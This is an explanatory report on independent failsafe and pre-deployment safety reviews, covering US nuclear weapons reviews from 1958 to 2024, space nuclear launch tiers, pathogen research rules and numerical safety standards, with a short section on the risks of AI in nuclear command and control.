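# Failsafe reviews for high-risk technologies: how independent safety review before deployment works and how much it can be expected to reduce risk

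## What a failsafe review is

A failsafe review examines how a dangerous system could fail catastrophically and what would stop such a failure. The reviewers are people outside the line of responsibility for the system. The term comes from nuclear weapons, and the United States reviewed its arsenal under that name in 1990–92 and again in 2022–24. Reactors, spacecraft with nuclear power sources, aircraft and new drugs go through similar reviews before anyone may use them, and some of the most capable AI models now go through a voluntary version. Reviews differ in who examines the system, what evidence they see and whether they can stop the system from being used. These differences strongly affect how much a review reduces risk.

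### Failsafe measures

A failsafe measure is a feature or rule that keeps a failure from becoming a catastrophe. One example is the dead man's throttle on a train, a pedal or lever that the driver has to keep pressed. If the driver dies at the controls, the pressure comes off and the train makes an emergency stop. The throttle limits the harm from a driver's collapse without making a collapse less likely. TIME's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, an account of American bomber operations from the late 1950s, gives the underlying engineering principle that designers should assume a device will fail if it can, and design it so that the failure does little or no harm.

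Merriam-Webster's *Fail-safe* entry dates the adjective to 1931. One of its earliest known nuclear uses is in a top-secret 1958 note from the head of the US Air Force to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, now public as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. Soviet missiles were about to cut the warning of an attack to minutes. If bombers waited on the ground for a firm decision, they might never take off, but if they left for their targets on a radar alarm, they might start a war over a false echo. The Air Force therefore planned to send the bombers up early, with crews briefed to turn round at a set point on the route unless they received a "go" word. On 1 March 1958 the chief of staff ordered Strategic Air Command, the force that flew the nuclear bombers, to launch automatically under that rule in a defence emergency.

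A bomber that received no order to go on therefore flew back to base, even if the cause was a dead radio or a lost message. According to TIME, crews who did hear the order checked it with base, cross-checked the message and frequency in case of a decoy, and waited for another confirmation.

The rule had a price, and the Air Force measured it. In tests the "go" word reached 95% of the aircraft, so about one crew in twenty would have turned back in a real war. The same conflict runs through every later judgement of nuclear safeguards. The 1990–92 reviewers had to examine nuclear command and control, which is the people, sensors, links and procedures by which nuclear weapons are ordered, used or withheld. Their mandate, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), set a dual requirement: assurance against unauthorised use, and assurance that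 an authorised order would go through reliably and on time. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American non-profit that campaigns for such reviews.)

The Air Force adopted the rule mainly because its chief of staff worried about losing the bombers on the ground, not for safety. The turn-back point made it acceptable to launch them on a warning that might be false. The Air Force thus used part of the added safety to put more armed bombers in the air on weaker evidence. Any estimate of how much a failsafe measure lowers risk has to allow for such changes in how the technology is used.

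A failsafe measure also needs a harmless state that the system can enter when something goes wrong. A train can stop and a bomber can go home, but nobody can turn back a missile, as the chief of staff pointed out in the same memorandum. Safeguards for missiles have to work before launch or destroy the weapon in flight. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives three examples of measures in use: permissive action links, which are coded locks on the weapon; arm/safe switches, which prevent detonation even if other safety steps fail; and the two-person rule, which prevents anyone from launching or detonating a weapon alone. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires both people to know enough to detect a wrong or unauthorised step in the task.

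Some writers use "failsafe" more broadly. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) applies it both to hardware and to policies such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first and limits on the president's sole authority to order their use.

### Why a measure needs a review

A failsafe measure can be in place and still be inadequate. In *Guarding the unthinkable*, Berghofer (2025) therefore distinguishes failsafe measures from the practice of reviewing them, and adds that measures go out of date as new threats appear. The bomber rule illustrates the difference between having a measure and having an adequate one. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the rule foolproof, and TIME reported that it ruled out a world war started by one aircrew's "aberration". Crews had permission to arm their weapons only beyond the turn-back point.

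But the rule only required crews to have permission. Burr (2010) quotes the pilot Don Clawson, who wrote that the B-52 had no electronic interlock to stop a crew from arming and dropping its bombs. The rule therefore protected well against a lost message but hardly at all against a crew that decided to go on without permission. A reviewer's job is to ask which failures a word like "foolproof" covers.

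A failsafe review is an independent examination of whether a system's failsafe measures are adequate, and it ends in recommendations or a verdict. The developer is the organisation that builds or operates the system, such as a company, a weapons laboratory or an air force. A reviewer is independent if they do not depend on the developer for pay, appointment, career prospects or access to evidence. Even an outsider is not independent in any useful sense if they see only what the developer chooses to show.

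Developers miss their own errors because they test a system against the failures they thought of while designing it, so they overlook the same assumptions in testing that they overlooked in the design. Their schedule, budget and often their reputation also depend on a good result. For American nuclear weapons, the Department of Defense bars anyone directly responsible for designing, developing or producing a system from the group that reviews it. Reviewers may also use a red team, a group assigned to attack a design or an argument and find its weaknesses.

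Many industries have become safer by investigating accidents and improving the next model. Where even one accident may be intolerable, the first lesson comes too late. Experience also accumulates far too slowly to confirm that a very small risk is small. The Pentagon's design criterion for a warhead in normal storage and operation allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of premature nuclear detonation over the warhead's lifetime. Confirming that figure from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion warhead lifetimes without a detonation, and the world's arsenals have never held more than some tens of thousands of warheads at once. A record with no detonations is therefore compatible with a risk thousands of times above the criterion.

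Engineers fill the gap with probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the probability of an accident from the chances of the failures that must occur together to cause it. Suppose a detonation requires two safeguards to fail, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of both is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that would disable both at once, the total rises to roughly 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher, even though each safeguard would still pass a test on its own. The fire is a common-cause failure, a single cause that defeats several safeguards the designers assumed would fail separately. The hard part of the assessment is judging whether two safeguards share a weakness, and someone who did not design them can help most with that judgement.

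### Three forms of review

A government can appoint a one-off commission to examine systems already in service, as the United States did for both of its failsafe reviews. Berghofer describes the reviewers as semi-independent, meaning that they had access to classified information but did not belong to the nuclear enterprise. The weapons stay in service while the commission works, and the government then decides which of its recommendations to adopt.

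NTI defines nuclear failsafe reviews as periodic, but the two American reviews so far were some thirty years apart. No other nuclear-armed state has publicly done a comprehensive review, though some may do similar checks under another name. France covers many of the same issues through its *contrôle gouvernemental*, a section of the defence code that separates the chain responsible for security from the chain that would carry out an order. French officials tend to reject the term "fail-safe". Britain has a secretive group that audits the vulnerability of its deterrent.

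A standing review, by contrast, takes place before each deployment because a rule requires it. American nuclear weapons also go through one, with much less publicity. The Department of Defense requires a pre-operational safety study of each new or modified weapon system, early enough for approved safety rules to be in force 60 days before the system becomes operational. The White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019) required NASA to set up a board to review launches of spacecraft that carry reactors or radioactive power sources. The board replaced the ad hoc panels that, as Helton, Garman and colleagues note, had reviewed these launches since the 1960s. It sends its findings to the head of the agency that wants to launch, who would usually like the mission to go ahead. That official makes the decision, except for the most hazardous missions, which need authorisation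 from the White House.

A regulator that issues licences has the strongest power, because the developer may not proceed without one, as in nuclear power. In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a rule meant to make the licensing of advanced reactors faster and cheaper. The rule gives applicants more freedom in how they reach a safe design, but the Commission still determines whether the safety case is adequate, according to the law firm Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). The regulator also makes decisions at more than one stage. The wider reform that the NRC (2026) proposed in July covers design approval, construction, operation, licence renewal and decommissioning.

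The form of review can depend as much on who the developer is as on the hazard. A company needs a licence from the Secretary of Transportation to launch a spacecraft with a reactor on board, but if NASA launches the same craft, NASA's own head may be able to authorise it.

In the nuclear field, commissions conduct "failsafe" reviews of weapons already in service. The counterpart for new systems is pre-deployment review, a safety review that a standing board or licensing regulator completes before anyone uses the system. The design can still change before deployment, which is why the Department of Defense schedules its first safety study ahead of full-scale engineering. Once a system is in service, responding to the same finding means a retrofit, a new operating rule or a withdrawal, and the system keeps running if nobody acts.

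### The steps of a review

Each form goes through six steps: a trigger, a standard, a safety case, an independent examination, a verdict and follow-up.

The trigger is whatever obliges someone to hold the review, such as an act of Congress, a planned launch or a licence application. The standard sets how safe the technology must be. Without one, reviewers can list weaknesses but cannot judge whether the technology is safe enough. For space launches, the White House set numerical guidelines, including one that the chance of an accident exposing any member of the public to more than 25 rem of radiation should not exceed 1 in 100,000.

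The developer then submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument applies only to that use. For example, a space mission may rely on an earlier analysis of the same power source only within the conditions that analysis covered, and anything outside them needs new work. A commission may have no safety case to start from and must then assemble the material itself. The 1990–92 committee drew on three working groups and five study groups.

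Independent examination varies in depth. The space board looks for gaps in the developer's analysis and may ask for more analysis, but it is not required to repeat the developer's work or do its own. The groups that review nuclear weapons in service read a package of technical data beforehand and also watch crews at work, with training or inert weapons where possible.

A verdict may be a set of recommendations, a finding on whether the system meets the standard, or a legal decision. It never brings the risk to zero. The risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place is the residual risk, and someone has to accept it. The Department of Defense concedes that its safeguards give no absolute assurance, and a review group that finds a weapon system below standard may still draft rules that let the system keep operating with a known vulnerability.

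Follow-up is the easiest step to neglect. Each July the American armed services report on the corrective actions still open from earlier weapon reviews. Every nuclear weapon system is also reviewed again at least every five years, and the new group has to check what became of the old findings. A one-off commission has no successor to check what became of its advice. Working from the public record, NTI found compelling evidence that the Pentagon had carried out the first commission's advice on coded locks for submarine missiles, but very little information about what happened to much of the rest.

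## The American reviews of nuclear weapons, 1990 to 2024

Between 1990 and 2024 the United States held two failsafe reviews of its nuclear forces, along with narrower reviews of warhead safety and of the units that handle the weapons. Most of the failsafe findings are still secret, but audits that followed a 2014 review of the nuclear forces show in some detail how slowly the Pentagon acts on advice.

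### The Drell panel on warhead safety

In 1990 the armed services committees of Congress asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of American warheads. The review covered accidents, such as a fire or crash that could scatter a warhead's plutonium or set off a nuclear explosion.

The most pressing case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert. Its warhead had no modern electrical safety system. Drell, Foster and Townes recount in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1990) that warnings about the missile went back to 1974. A fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing near the runway, might have spread plutonium or even caused a nuclear detonation. Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney took the missiles off alert in June 1990, after the concern became public.

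The missing safety system seals the firing circuits behind a barrier. Power can reach them only when two "strong links" are closed. One closes when the operator enters a code, and the other when the weapon senses the motion of its proper flight. Tests suggested that an accident would get past a single link less than once in a thousand times, so the chance of it getting past two independent links is below one in a million. A "weak link" is designed to burn out early in a fire, which disables the weapon. The system entered service in 1977, but at the start of 1990 only 52% of the stockpile had it.

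The panel also had results from three-dimensional simulations of a detonation, which faster computers had recently made possible. These showed that for some warheads the older two-dimensional models had understated the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. Better understanding of a system is a good reason to review it again, even if the system itself has not changed.

Some safety improvements would have required only a small loss of performance. In 1983 the designers of the warhead for the new Trident II missile chose a conventional explosive over one that is much harder to set off by accident. Using the safer explosive would have meant giving up one warhead in eight, or perhaps a tenth of the missile's range, or a modest amount of explosive power. The designers wanted the full range and thought the safety gain insignificant because the missiles were so isolated during handling. Drell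 and colleagues were less sure, and called for a national policy review of whether such missiles were acceptable.

A presidential task group had already complained about delay in 1985. It found that engineers had identified ways to make the stockpile safer in 1973, but that work on the weapons began only in 1984. A second panel warned in 1988 that attention to safety had waned. In their full report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), Drell and colleagues attributed part of the problem to who checked the weapons' safety. The armed service that used a weapon always chaired the two standing groups concerned with its safety. Most members also reported to that service, so they had to raise any safety objection against their own employer.

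The panel proposed a red team for every weapon in the stockpile or under development. The country's two rival design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, would each lead the review of the other's warheads, and nobody from a weapon's development team could sit on its red team. If the red team and the designers could not agree, the red team could appeal to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. In any dispute, the designers would have to show that the weapon was safe, and a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough.

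A joint advisory committee would oversee the whole process and report directly to both secretaries. The government did set up a committee of that name. It was producing reports by 1995, as shown by extracts from one that a later task force under the retired general Larry Welch reprinted. The Federal Register's *Renewal of the Joint Advisory Committee on Nuclear Weapons Surety* (2000) describes it as having four to seven members and advising both departments.

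### The Kirkpatrick committee

The first failsafe review examined who can fire nuclear weapons and on whose orders. Accounts of what triggered it differ. Andreasen credits the administration of George H. W. Bush, acting at the urging of Senator Sam Nunn, while Berghofer writes that Congress mandated it. Cheney chartered the committee and received its advice. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired it, with a retired admiral as her deputy. Much of what the public knows about the review comes from NTI, which Nunn, the review's original sponsor, now co-chairs.

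In the committee's charter, Cheney asked it to look for weaknesses in nuclear command and control. He also asked whether coded devices on weapons at sea, and devices to destroy any weapon after launch, were desirable and feasible. More broadly, the committee was to consider how to reduce the risk that an accident, misreading, terrorism or an unexpected technical breakthrough would lead to war.

Three working groups, on security, technology and risk reduction, assisted the committee. Five study groups also supplied it with material. NTI lists their subjects as policy and requirements, weapon systems, command and control, remote destruct options, and positive control devices (the coded locks). To protect its independence, the committee heard from leading authorities outside government, used red teams, and considered dissent from the study groups' results. The public cannot tell what the dissenters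 argued or whether they changed anything, because the government has released only a heavily redacted version of the final report.

Coded locks were a hard case because nuclear weapons had to be protected against unauthorised use and guaranteed to be available for authorised use. A lock that stops a rogue crew will also stop a loyal one if the code does not arrive.

### Coded locks and destruct devices

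By 1990 other American nuclear weapons had coded locks (permissive action links), but those on missile submarines did not. A submarine's crew decoded the launch message and compared part of it with a sealed code kept on board under two-person control. If the two matched, the crew had everything they needed to fire. The Navy argued that a lock would be redundant because a submarine launch takes so many people.

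The committee recommended locking an essential part of the launch system in a safe that the crew could open only with a combination sent from outside with the order to fire. According to the retired submariner Mel Lyman in the Naval Submarine League's *Crimson Tide*, Cheney endorsed the findings and ordered compliance, and President Clinton later turned the requirement into a presidential directive. Lyman writes that the Navy then required that the device not delay a launch, lengthen the launch message, make the missiles less reliable or alter equipment that the British also used.

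The engineers chose to secure the captain's key in a new safe. The safe has two locks with the same combination, and either one opens the door, so one jammed lock cannot block an authorised launch. A team on shore sets the combination in two halves, and nobody on the team knows both. The crew can work out the combination only from a value in the launch message. The Navy installed the safes in the summer of 1997 and put the system fully into force on 1 October, about five years after the committee reported.

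This locks one component of the launch system rather than the individual missiles, so it is not strictly a permissive action link, but it still gives the crew a second check on the order. Separate organisations produce the sealed code and the safe combination and distribute them by independent routes. Only the top of the command has both values, so someone who stole one could not use it to forge a launch order.

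Lyman insists that fear of a rogue crew had nothing to do with the change. He says the committee examined that fear, found it baseless, and recommended the safe because the Cold War was over and captains would have more confidence in a genuine order. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's charter, which put unauthorised use first. Lyman had served in submarines and ran weapons safety work for a laboratory, so he knew the system well but was hardly neutral about doubts over submarine crews. The government has withheld some passages, which may include those that would settle the point.

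A destruct device would act later, after the missile had been launched. The study group considered such devices for land-based and submarine missiles, cruise missiles, short-range missiles and bombs, and arrived at five options: passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source. The public summary does not define them. An "active enable" device would presumably keep the warhead inert unless it received a signal in flight, much like the "go" word for the bombers of 1958. An "active destruct" device would presumably let the missile fly on unless someone ordered it to destroy itself. An enemy could disarm a real strike by jamming the enable signal, or destroy American missiles in flight by stealing the destruct code.

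### What became of the fifty steps

Andreasen, a former White House arms control official, writes that the committee "authorized" more than 50 steps to guard against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use. An advisory committee can only recommend steps, so the figure is better read as the number it proposed. The public record confirms far fewer changes.

The submarine safes are well documented. The Pentagon clarified some of its procedures for the launch messages, according to at least one public statement. At least four of the committee's proposals for reducing the risk of war also appear in a paper from Cheney's office dated November 1991, when the committee was still working. NTI cannot tell whether the committee influenced the paper, the paper influenced the committee, or both reflected what seemed sensible at the time. The record contains the least about destruct devices and the parts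 of command and control other than coded locks. A paragraph on China is entirely blacked out.

The Pentagon may have adopted most of the more than fifty proposals in secret, or rejected some for good reasons, though only one change is well documented. Even a full count of adopted proposals would be a poor measure of how much the risk fell, because a minor procedural fix would count the same as taking the launch key away from every submarine captain in the fleet. To estimate the reduction, outsiders would need to know which failures each measure prevented and how likely those failures had been, and nobody has published that information.

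### The 2014 review and its audits

A more open review of the nuclear forces shows more clearly what happens to recommendations. In 2007 the Air Force moved nuclear weapons from North Dakota to Louisiana without authorisation, and in 2008 officials discovered that the military had shipped nuclear-related parts to Taiwan by mistake. Inquiries, dismissals and reorganisations followed. A few years later, after new scandals that included missile crews cheating on tests, the Secretary of Defense ordered an independent review. It dealt more with management and morale than with failsafe measures, but the reviewers specifically asked what had happened to earlier recommendations.

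A 2014 report to the Department of Defense said that service members saw many key recommendations from past reviews as having had "only marginal impact". The response to the 2007 and 2008 incidents had brought real improvements, but in many areas attention soon faded. The reviewers attributed this to the lack of a clearly responsible person senior enough to see the changes through.

The reviewers also found that checking could do harm. Units had begun to organise their work around passing inspections, and each failed inspection led to more inspections, which left tired crews less time to train. The worst example was the personnel reliability programme, which decides who is fit to handle nuclear weapons. The Kirkpatrick committee had recommended higher standards for personnel reliability in 1992, but by 2014 the programme involved so much record-keeping that, in the reviewers' judgement, it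 no longer served its purpose. The Pentagon had already dropped most of the excess paperwork from its rules, but the reviewers could not find one commander who had stopped doing it. Most commanders admitted that they kept it up as protection against inspectors.

Congress then had the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency, track the follow-up. The independent review, an internal one and a memorandum from the commander of the nuclear forces had produced 175 recommendations, which the Pentagon split into 247 tasks. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), the Pentagon had closed 165 of these tasks, about two-thirds, by May 2021, and another 11 were awaiting a final decision. It had closed only nine tasks since the previous year's audit, partly because the pandemic had cut the number of oversight meetings.

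Closing a task did not always mean solving the problem. The Pentagon also reviewed nuclear command and control in 2015 and made 13 recommendations. By 2021 it had closed eight, and officials had proposed closing four more. They told the auditors this was because regular processes now existed for working on the problems, not because all the problems had been solved. For many of the tasks concerning guards at nuclear bases, the Pentagon measured progress with morale surveys, and GAO judged the survey data unreliable because of data-entry errors, gaps and low response rates.

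The audits led to some corrections. In October 2022 the Pentagon told its departments to check every year whether they were measuring the right things, and GAO accepted this as a fix. Some of the 2014 recommendations were still open then, and officials said most of these involved long equipment programmes or needed time before anyone could judge the results.

This record exists because Congress ordered repeated audits and GAO could publish much of what it found. It is the best available guide to what may have happened to the fifty steps, although management advice may be easier to neglect than an order to install a safe.

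### The review of 2022–24

Section 1644 of the defence act for fiscal year 2022 required the Secretary of Defense to arrange a second failsafe review. Congress cited new threats "in the cyber, space, and information warfare domains". The review was to be an independent study of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear systems, conducted in a similar manner to the first. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* says the section required a federal advisory committee to be chartered, but the passage that Andreasen quotes does not require one. In October 2022, the Biden administration made its own commitment to a review, covering the weapons, the command and control network, and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it.

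Andreasen expected results in autumn 2024, and Berghofer writes that the reviewers finished shortly before the Trump administration took office in January 2025. None of the published accounts by Andreasen, Berghofer or NTI names a reviewer or reports a finding. Berghofer writes that, as of October 2025, the new administration had said nothing publicly about the review or about acting on it.

Congress has probably been briefed on the results, but this is not confirmed. NTI states that the review "was concluded in 2024 and briefed to Congress", on an undated page that cites work from 2025, but gives no date or document for the briefing. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not heard the results. NTI's account is more credible because NTI worked with Congress to get the review and states directly that the briefing happened, while Berghofer was only assuming. They could both be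 right if the briefing took place after Berghofer wrote.

A briefing would in any case be a modest safeguard. Congress also received a classified briefing on the first review. Members who hear such a briefing can ask questions and withhold money, but they cannot show the findings to outside experts or tell voters that the Pentagon has failed to carry out a recommendation.

### Reviews in other nuclear states

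Since 2020 NTI and three networks of former officials and experts in Europe and Asia have urged every nuclear-armed state to review its own failsafe measures. In 2023 Nunn and four other senior figures, including a former British defence secretary and a former Russian foreign minister, made the call with 34 other signatories. The proposal is attractive because a state can carry out a review alone, without a treaty or foreign inspectors. NTI has held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan.

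Progress has been slow for several reasons. "Fail-safe" translates badly into Chinese and Russian. Some states without nuclear weapons suspect that making arsenals safer will become a substitute for reducing them. Berghofer also concedes that Russia and China may not respond even if the Western powers become more open.

France publishes the outline of its *contrôle gouvernemental* and reports on it to parliament. The last substantial update, in 2024, was made to deal with new threats to information systems. Britain publishes much less. When a peer asked in 1995 whether the country's new Trident missiles would have coded locks, the minister declined to comment in detail (Hansard, 1995).

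British missile submarines can fire without a code from London, a fact that is now public. Gower (2019), a former submarine commander who was later the defence ministry's senior policy officer for nuclear command and control, describes the system in *United Kingdom*. Each prime minister leaves a sealed letter aboard every missile submarine, with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. A captain in that position could not receive a code, so the submarine has to sail with everything it needs to fire. Britain relies on people and procedures instead. Two authenticated operators handle the prime minister's order at every stage, and on board two officers other than the captain must verify it. In peacetime the missiles have no targets set and are several days from being ready to fire.

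American and British submarines carry the same missile, but the two governments have resolved the dual requirement in opposite ways. The British rule protects the ability to retaliate after London is destroyed, but it requires trusting the crew. A reviewer could not call either arrangement adequate without knowing which failure the government fears more, which is a political choice. Because governments can make that choice differently, other states cannot simply copy the one American measure known to have come out of a failsafe review.

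### AI in nuclear command and control

The newest argument in NTI's campaign is that reviews are becoming more urgent as states modernise their arsenals and as AI and cyber tools spread through military systems. NTI gives no example of an AI failure in a nuclear system, so its argument rests on the pace of these changes.

The submarine safe shows why AI would need its own review. The safe cannot check whether the president had good reason to give an order, only whether the order is genuine. If an AI system misread sensor data and reported an attack that was not happening, a president who believed the report might send a real order. The sealed code would match and the safe would open, even with every safeguard on board working as designed.

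Reviewers would therefore have to examine the warning systems and the advice that reaches a leader in the few minutes available. The 2022–24 review had the authority to do that, since its scope included warning and attack assessment. Whether it looked at AI is not public. AI systems change far faster than launch keys, and a country that waits another thirty years for its next failsafe review would be examining tools its forces had relied on for decades.

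## Deciding what must be reviewed, when, and to what standard

Both American failsafe reviews took place only because somebody in government asked for them. A standing regime instead sets in advance which systems need a review, at what stage, and how safe those systems must be. American rules for nuclear-powered spacecraft, pathogen research, nuclear weapons and reactors differ considerably on these points.

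### Sorting spacecraft by hazard

According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), a 1977 directive effectively required presidential approval for every US launch of a spacecraft with a nuclear system on board. A 2019 White House memorandum replaced this requirement with a system that sorts launches into three tiers.

| Tier | What puts a launch in the tier | Who authorises a government launch |
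|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive sources of up to 100,000 times the "A2" amount | Head of the sponsoring agency |
| II | Sources above that amount; or a chance of at least 1 in 1,000,000 that an accident exposes a member of the public to 5–25 rem; or a reactor fuelled with low-enriched uranium | Head of the sponsoring agency, after the interagency safety board has reported |
| III | A chance of at least 1 in 1,000,000 that an accident exposes a member of the public to more than 25 rem; or a reactor with any other nuclear fuel | The president or, for most civilian launches, the head of the White House science office |

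The A2 amount, which comes from international transport rules, is roughly the most of a given radioactive material that may travel in a package not built to survive a severe accident. A dose of 25 rem is about what an American receives from natural background radiation in eighty years.

The Mars 2020 mission shows how the sorting works. The generator on its Perseverance rover held about 4.8 kg of plutonium dioxide, with a radioactivity of about 2,200 terabecquerels. The A2 amount for plutonium-238 is 0.001 terabecquerels, so the rover carried about 2.2 million times that, or 22 times the Tier I ceiling. The plutonium alone put the mission in at least Tier II. It would have been in Tier III only if the safety analysis had found at least a one-in-a-million chance that an accident would expose someone to more than 25 rem.

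A reactor is easier to assign to a tier. NASA plans to launch a small one, Space Reactor-1 Freedom, by 2028, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Releases Space Nuclear Initiative*. It would start in Tier II if it used low-enriched uranium, but highly enriched uranium would put it straight into Tier III, however safe the design, because that fuel can also be used in weapons.

A mission triggers review at a much lower risk than the acceptable limit in the guidelines. The guidelines allow a chance of up to 1 in 100,000 of a dose above 25 rem, but a mission with a 1 in 200,000 chance would still need White House approval. For doses of 5–25 rem, they allow 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the chance that triggers the board's review. This margin is useful because the agency that wants to launch makes the first risk estimate. Even if it underestimates the risk of a dose above 25 rem tenfold,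 a mission whose true risk is right at the guideline will still reach the higher tier.

Outsiders can check the amount of plutonium or the type of fuel fairly easily, but they cannot check a probability without going through the whole analysis. Under NASA's *Nuclear Flight Safety* (2022), the part of NASA responsible for a mission also categorises its nuclear material. The simple triggers limit how far a favourable analysis can lower the tier. (Several AI laws use the computing power spent on training a model for the same purpose.)

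The tiers appear to be unchanged since 2019. In April 2026 the White House (2026) told agencies to look for ways to approve launches faster, such as accepting one another's safety analyses. In August it issued *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), which overrides earlier memoranda where they conflict with it but has no provision on nuclear payloads.

### Which pathogen research counts

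For years, the American rules on pathogen research required review of a much narrower range of work. A 2012 policy covered 15 named agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. In 2017 the health department added a review by a departmental panel for work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. To qualify, the pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to be highly virulent.

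By the usual public counts, only three or four projects reached the panel in the years that followed. This is weak evidence that little risky work was going on, because the definition could exclude a virus that spread very fast but killed a small share of those infected, even though such a virus might kill millions. The agency considering whether to fund a project also decided whether to refer it to the panel, so risky work that did meet the definition could also have gone unreferred.

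The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaced these rules and a 2024 policy meant to succeed them. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a shift from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research as the basis for coverage. Research on any microbe or biological toxin can now be covered.

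The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which species it infects, and re-creating an extinct agent. An agency may fund a project that could only potentially lead to such an outcome after review by a single independent body for the whole government. That body receives a full assessment of risks and benefits, but its main task is to make sure the project falls outside the banned class.

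The wider scope depends on loosely defined terms. An outcome counts as possible if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would think it "technically possible, but highly unlikely". Two virologists could easily disagree about which description fits the same experiment. The Chinese site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter rules, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. It also describes 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 under an earlier order. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The projects stay paused until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new reviews. The policy gave agencies until mid-October 2026 to establish the review body and until January 2027 to complete their guidance.

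Too broad a trigger for review is bad for safety as well as science, because reviewers who have to read hundreds of harmless proposals have less time for the dangerous ones.

The new trigger is still easy to avoid in some ways. Researchers decide for themselves whether their proposal might be in scope, and attest to it in writing. Their institution certifies the application, and the funding agency checks it. Each year, the review body may also audit up to 25% of the proposals declared out of scope, but the policy sets no minimum. Researchers who make a false declaration can lose their grants and up to five years of eligibility, a serious threat to those who depend on federal funding.

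It is a much weaker threat to a private company. An institution that takes federal funds has to screen all its life sciences research, including privately funded work, and report what it finds, while one that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to do something similar. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in the federal rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The White House concedes that closing the gap for pathogen research needs further legislation.

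Purely computational work is also mostly exempt. If a researcher uses software to design a new form of a virus, the policy applies only once somebody proposes to make it. This is reasonable if the physical experiment is the dangerous step, but less reasonable if the design itself would help someone outside the review system.

A trigger can also become outdated because it refers to a technique. For nearly fifty years, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) biosafety guidelines have centred on recombinant and synthetic genetic material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them to all biohazards while reducing the paperwork for low-risk work.

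### Numerical and qualitative standards

American nuclear weapons must meet both numerical and qualitative standards. The one-in-a-billion limit on accidental detonation applies only in normal conditions, which the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines as those the weapon should survive in working order, such as a fall of up to two inches in its container. In abnormal conditions, such as an aircraft crash, a lightning strike or a fire on a ship, the weapon need not work afterwards, but the chance of a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a million per accident.

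A separate criterion covers the conventional explosive that surrounds the nuclear core. If that explosive goes off at any single point, as it might when a bullet hits it, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The Department of Defense requires the nuclear design to meet this limit without relying on a separate safety device.

The limits become looser as the weapon gets closer to its target. Between launch and the final arming signal, a warhead's chance of detonating too early must be no more than 1 in 10,000. For a bomb that has received its pre-arming signal, the chance of a premature detonation that would endanger the aircraft must be no more than 1 in 1,000.

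The accident limit applies to each accident, so the total risk also depends on how many accidents happen. If thirty weapons that only just met the limit were each in a serious accident, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation would be about 1 in 33,000. The armed services can therefore raise the overall risk by flying the weapons more often, even if the designer has met the limit.

The numbers also leave out some of the failures that most worried the Kirkpatrick committee. They cover faults in the weapon's components when it receives no signals beyond those specified, such as monitoring signals. A crew that arms a weapon without permission is outside them. Four qualitative standards fill this gap. The department must:

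- prevent weapons in accidents, and weapons that a crew has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear yield;
- prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without authority;
- prevent anyone from doing so inadvertently, in normal conditions and credible accidents;
- keep the weapons adequately secure.

The department's reviewers may use probabilistic risk assessments to help judge whether a weapon meets the standards on accidents and inadvertent launch. The manual does not suggest using them for deliberate misuse or security. This is sensible because past failure rates are a poor guide to sabotage. A saboteur looks for the weakest safeguard and can change plans if that safeguard is strengthened.

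The Department of Energy builds the warheads, and the stated aim of its order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2009) is to make a detonation as unlikely as is reasonably practicable, so "prevent" cannot be taken literally. Reviewers therefore have to consider cost and effort, and they can disagree about what is practicable. The dispute over the Trident II explosive was partly a disagreement of this kind.

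A numerical standard can be flexible too. Under the space guidelines, officials "should, as appropriate, seek to ensure" that the limits are met. NASA's administrator may decide to depart from the 2019 memorandum, after which NASA has to inform the White House science office. For reactors, the legal test is whether the plant gives "adequate protection" to the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. One is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a typical neighbour's risk of dying in an accident, but the NRC does not make this a condition of each licence.

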